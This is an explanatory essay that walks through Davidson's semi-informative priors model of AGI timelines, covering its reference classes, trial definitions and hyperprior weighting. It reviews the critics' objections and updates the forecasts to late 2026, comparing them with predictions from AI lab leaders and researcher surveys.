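The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success. The estimate for the next year falls to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the first change far too large and the last too small, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 virtual successes raises the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

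The first-trial probability is much harder to estimate, and it affects the forecast most. Values from 1/3,000 to 1/50 give forecasts from 0.5% to 12%. Davidson's best guess is 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the best guess for the first-trial probability itself. That value would have made the chance of AGI by 2036 15%.

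### Four reference classes

To choose N, Davidson looks at four groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way. He considers the arguments from all four fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
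| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class contains 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, which took a median of 75 years. Because this class leaves out fields that failed, Davidson cautiously estimates only a 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The lower bound of 1/3,000 corresponds to 3% in a century. He thinks anything lower would be hard to defend for a goal that most experts consider feasible and that well-funded organisations are pursuing.

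The limit of 1/130 comes from counting two transformative events in all of history. Two events in 10,000 years would average one every 5,000 years. But technology advanced slowly for most of that time, so Davidson assumes that the chance of such an event in any year is proportional to that year's progress. An ancient year then counts as a small fraction of a modern one. Two events in the equivalent of 260 modern years would give a rate of 1/130. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance must be lower. The limit also depends on which events count as transformative. If only one past event was as large as AGI would be, the limit halves to 1/260, and Davidson accepts that there may have been none.

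The next class tests a probability for AGI by applying it to ten fields that are each trying to build a transformative technology. The expected number of breakthroughs shouldn't be implausibly high. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 such technologies from all ten fields in ten years, which means a chance of less than 1/200 per field per year. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure, which may be why his limit for the first year is looser. The last class uses AI Impacts' old rate for mathematical conjectures, which no longer holds.

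From these four classes Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

### When the trying began

The start date matters a great deal at high first-trial probabilities and hardly at all at low ones. This table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, with yearly trials and one virtual success:

| First-trial probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
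|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Each date has some rationale. By about 2000, a billion dollars could buy a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain. In the mid-seventeenth century, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The argument for 5000 BC is that people have been trying to save themselves work since the first societies.

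The bottom row shows why a long record of failure can't by itself justify great scepticism. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/1,000 and sees 64 failures lowers it only to 1/1,064, so the 1.5% forecast comes almost entirely from what that person believed in 1956.

The forecasts in the last column are close to 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, but they count a year in the Bronze Age as much as a year at a modern laboratory. Davidson tries three ways of giving early years less weight, each time setting the average year from 1956 to 2020 equal to one trial. Weighting by world population turns the years from 5000 BC to 1956 into 168 trials, weighting by economic growth turns them into 220, and weighting by the growth of French output per person, a stand-in for technical progress, turns them into 139. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is then between 2.7% and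 3.1%, compared with 0.22% before the correction. Even Laplace's rule gives between 5% and 7%.

### Counting research and computing power

Counting calendar years as trials ignores how much work people do in them. Counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial accounts for this, but gives strange results when the workforce grows exponentially. If it grows by 11% a year, every decade contains about 1.8 times as much work as all the years before it. After many failures, the chance of success in the coming decade therefore settles at about 65%, even after a thousand years without success.

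Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. This follows from a standard model of research, in which the level of technology A grows according to

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes further progress easier, and evidence from many fields suggests that it is below 1. Dividing by A^φ and integrating makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years to date. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. If each such rise in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% of research.

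To convert the first-trial probability, Davidson assumes that 1/300 a year suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research has grown by about 11% a year by his preferred measure, published papers. A year of AI research then counts as about two and a half typical years of trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Other data on AI's growth range from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the forecast between 3.2% and 11%.

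Computing power has grown much faster than the workforce. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson starts the count at the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020, computing was about 100 billion times cheaper and spending on the largest run was 4.6 million times higher, so the run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considered two levels of spending on the largest run, $100 million and $100 billion.

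A trial is now a 1% increase in the largest run, and its first-trial probability has to come from somewhere. Davidson sets it in three ways and adds a fourth model that doesn't use trials:

| Basis for the estimate | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research | 7% | 13% |
| Even odds of AGI by the computation in a human brain over 30 years (10²⁴ operations) | 8.9% | 16% |
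| Even odds by the computation in all animal evolution (10⁴¹ operations) | 13% | 22% |
| Most of the probability spread evenly over each factor of ten from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ | 15% | 29% |

The exchange rate in the first row comes from image recognition. Over seven years, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power, while total research on AI roughly doubled.

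The third row gives higher probabilities than the second, even though evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one human childhood and youth, because the third row's count starts later. The second row counts from 1956 and gave AGI about even odds of arriving by 2020, so its failure to arrive greatly lowers the later probabilities. The third starts counting only when a training run reached 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human-sized brain for two weeks of debugging, on the assumption that AGI was impossible before then. GPT-3 was only about 300 times past that point, so there had been few failures to count.

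The average of the four rows, with equal weight on the two spending levels, is 15%. Davidson's central forecasts are therefore 4% when trials are measured in years, 8% when they are measured in research and 15% when they are measured in computing power. His low estimates for the three are almost the same (1.5%, 2% and 2%), because having trials arrive faster has little effect on the forecast of someone who starts out doubtful enough.

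### From several rules to 8%

Davidson combines rules based on these different measures of exposure. He gives each rule an initial weight, then adjusts it according to the probability the rule gave to AGI not arriving by 2020. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a button pops on 80% of presses or 1%. After one silent press, the chance that it is the 80% button falls from 50% to 17%. Rules that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020 lose weight in the same way.

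The initial weights are called a hyperprior, a prior over priors. The table reconstructs the calculation from Davidson's central inputs, with $1 billion spent on the largest run in 2036.

| Rule | Initial weight | Chance it gave of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Research | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computing power, by exchange rate with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
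| Computing power, human lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Computing power, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 7.4%, close to the 7.5% in Davidson's detailed table, which he rounds to 8%. His central forecast for 2100 is 20%.

The adjustment makes little difference here because none of the rules was badly wrong, but it would nearly eliminate Laplace's rule. If that rule starts with 80% of the weight and AGI being impossible gets 20%, the 64 failures by 2020 raise the weight on impossibility to 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1%. Replacing Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100 makes AGI less likely at the outset, but the forecast rises to 6.3% because the failures are less surprising and shift less weight to impossibility.

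### What the critics said

Three sets of academic reviewers assessed the report. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser questioned whether research resembles a series of identical independent trials. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern similarly argued that if AGI takes three breakthroughs in sequence, the chance of success changes after each one, and that a hostile government or a war between rivals could change it too.

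Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Adding requirements makes early success less likely, which leaves more probability for later years. A model with steps in a fixed order gave similar results. But both models assume only that at least one requirement is unmet. If we knew that three independent requirements were unmet, and used Laplace's rule for each, the chance of meeting them all by 2036 would be 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single requirement. The objection is therefore strongest for someone who can say what is still missing, and the report sets that kind of knowledge aside.

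Halpern mainly objected to reducing so much uncertainty to one number. He would keep a set of probability estimates, each with its own weight, and choose the action whose worst weighted regret is smallest. Davidson replied with an example in which one of five equally credible views holds that AGI is near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if that view is right and 0 otherwise, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 0.6, so someone maximising expected value would not invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone following Halpern's rule would invest. Davidson agreed that the question deserved more work but had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Halpern also suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors the report had missed, though he called it the most serious attempt at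 such a forecast he had seen.

Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions and make the reader dig for them. The complaint is partly fair here, because the forecast depends mainly on N and much of the argument for N is in supplementary documents.

One forum reader would still have used Laplace's rule, because the Dartmouth group was very optimistic. Davidson accepted that this was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not for one as high as 50%. Another reader suggested that interest in AI grows as AGI gets closer, so a person thinking about the question now is probably near the end of the wait. This is Gott's argument with a growing population of observers, and it has the weakness that Caves identified, because we already know the date on which we are asking.

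A third reader called the framework useless because no clear "first trial" ever took place, and its chance of success would reveal nothing about later ones. Davidson's partial answer is that the trials can be replaced with a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, in which 1/300 just means a median of 299 years. He expects any other reasonable curve with the same starting assumptions to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this isn't watertight. Neither point adds support for the 299-year median.

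### The same forecast in December 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 70 yearly trials will have failed and 10 will remain through the end of 2036. The formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, at a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 10/179, or 5.6%, at 1/100. Laplace's rule gives 12%. Past and future trials still add up to 80, so the denominators are the same as in 2020 and only the numerator has changed, from 16 to 10. The calculation leaves out everything else that happened in AI during those six years. If trials are measured in research instead, and the workforce keeps growing by 11% a year, the forecast falls from 8% to 5%.

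The version based on computing power needs an estimate of how much the largest training run has grown. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that such runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. Six years at that pace multiplies GPT-3's computation by 4,000 to 16,000. A round figure of 10,000 would exceed the growth of about 2,200-fold that Davidson's lower spending forecast implied for 2036.

The next table shows the results of applying his four methods from that point. In the first case, spending stays level and prices fall 18-fold over the decade, as he assumed. In the second, the largest run grows another 217-fold and reaches the level he expected for $100 billion. In the third, the largest run keeps growing at the recent pace and ends up about three million times its current size.

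| Basis for the estimate | Davidson's forecasts from 2020 | 18-fold growth | 217-fold growth | Three-million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7–13% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Human lifetime | 8.9–16% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 14% |
| Evolution | 13–22% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 20% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ | 15–29% | 6.7% | 13% | 35% |
| Average | 11–20% | 4.2% | 7.7% | 20% |

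The last column is hardly affordable. At the assumed prices, spending would have to rise about 180,000-fold, to more than $800 billion for one run even when starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million. In the middle case, the average is about half of Davidson's central 15%. Faster growth since 2020 has lowered the forecast because trials he expected to be spread over 16 years have already happened, and none succeeded.

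With these figures, Davidson's original weights and the middle case for computing power, the hyperprior gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The other two cases give 3% and 7%. Davidson had already calculated in 2021 that his 8% estimate would drop to 4.6% for anyone who could rule out AGI before 2025.

### Forecasts from people who look at the systems

The people building the systems give very different figures. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years.

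At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar count gives AGI a 0.3% chance in 2027 and a 0.8% chance by the end of 2029. To get from 0.3% to Legg's 65%, we would need evidence about 700 times as likely to appear if AGI is a year away as if it is not. For AGI by 2036, the starting probability is 2.6%, and evidence about 70 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by then as if it does not would be enough to reach 65%.

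Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of this kind. His imaginary hermit knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how they compare with brains or what researchers expect. Davidson said such evidence should override the base rate where it is reliable, just as nobody needs a base rate for the next iPhone once Apple has announced the release date. In 2021 he thought this evidence pointed to a lower chance of human-level AI in the near term, because AI systems then could not run a company or do scientific research.

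By late 2026 much of this evidence points the other way. AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems, and the length of the tasks they complete half the time has grown from minutes to more than a day of skilled work. Such systems would be surprising if the median wait for AGI were still 369 years, as the calendar count implies, so a factor of 70 against very long waits seems plausible. A factor of 700 in favour of 2027 is harder to justify, because a world in which AGI arrives in 2030 or 2033 would probably look much the same today as one in which it arrives in 2027.

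Some of the omitted evidence supports longer waits. Naam found that AI's useful range inside companies was far shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests suggested. Legg and Hassabis also work for a company trying to build AGI. In Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but almost everyone else underestimated progress.

### Which AGI has not arrived

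A count of zero is correct only for a particular event definition, and these forecasts do not share one:

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
| Legg, 2026 | AI does the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
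| Survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |

Hassabis sets a stricter standard than Legg, his colleague at Google DeepMind. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which few humans could have done. A system might meet Legg's definition years before it passed that test.

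The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, and their median dates were 69 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The wording alone must therefore have moved the answers by decades. Both dates are three years old, and researchers surveyed since then badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

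Davidson's method has the opposite fault, since its result barely changes with the definition of AGI. He concedes that his reference classes are too vague to distinguish a slightly easier version of AGI from a slightly harder one. Applying them to Legg's minimal AGI would probably give about 1/300 again.

Suppose that minimal AGI arrives in 2027, as Legg thinks likely, but still falls short of the best humans at some kinds of work. Legg's count would go from zero to one, while Davidson's would stay at zero. With another year counted as a failure, the calendar forecast for 2036 would fall from 2.6% to 2.4%, even though almost anyone who had watched minimal AGI arrive would raise their estimate.
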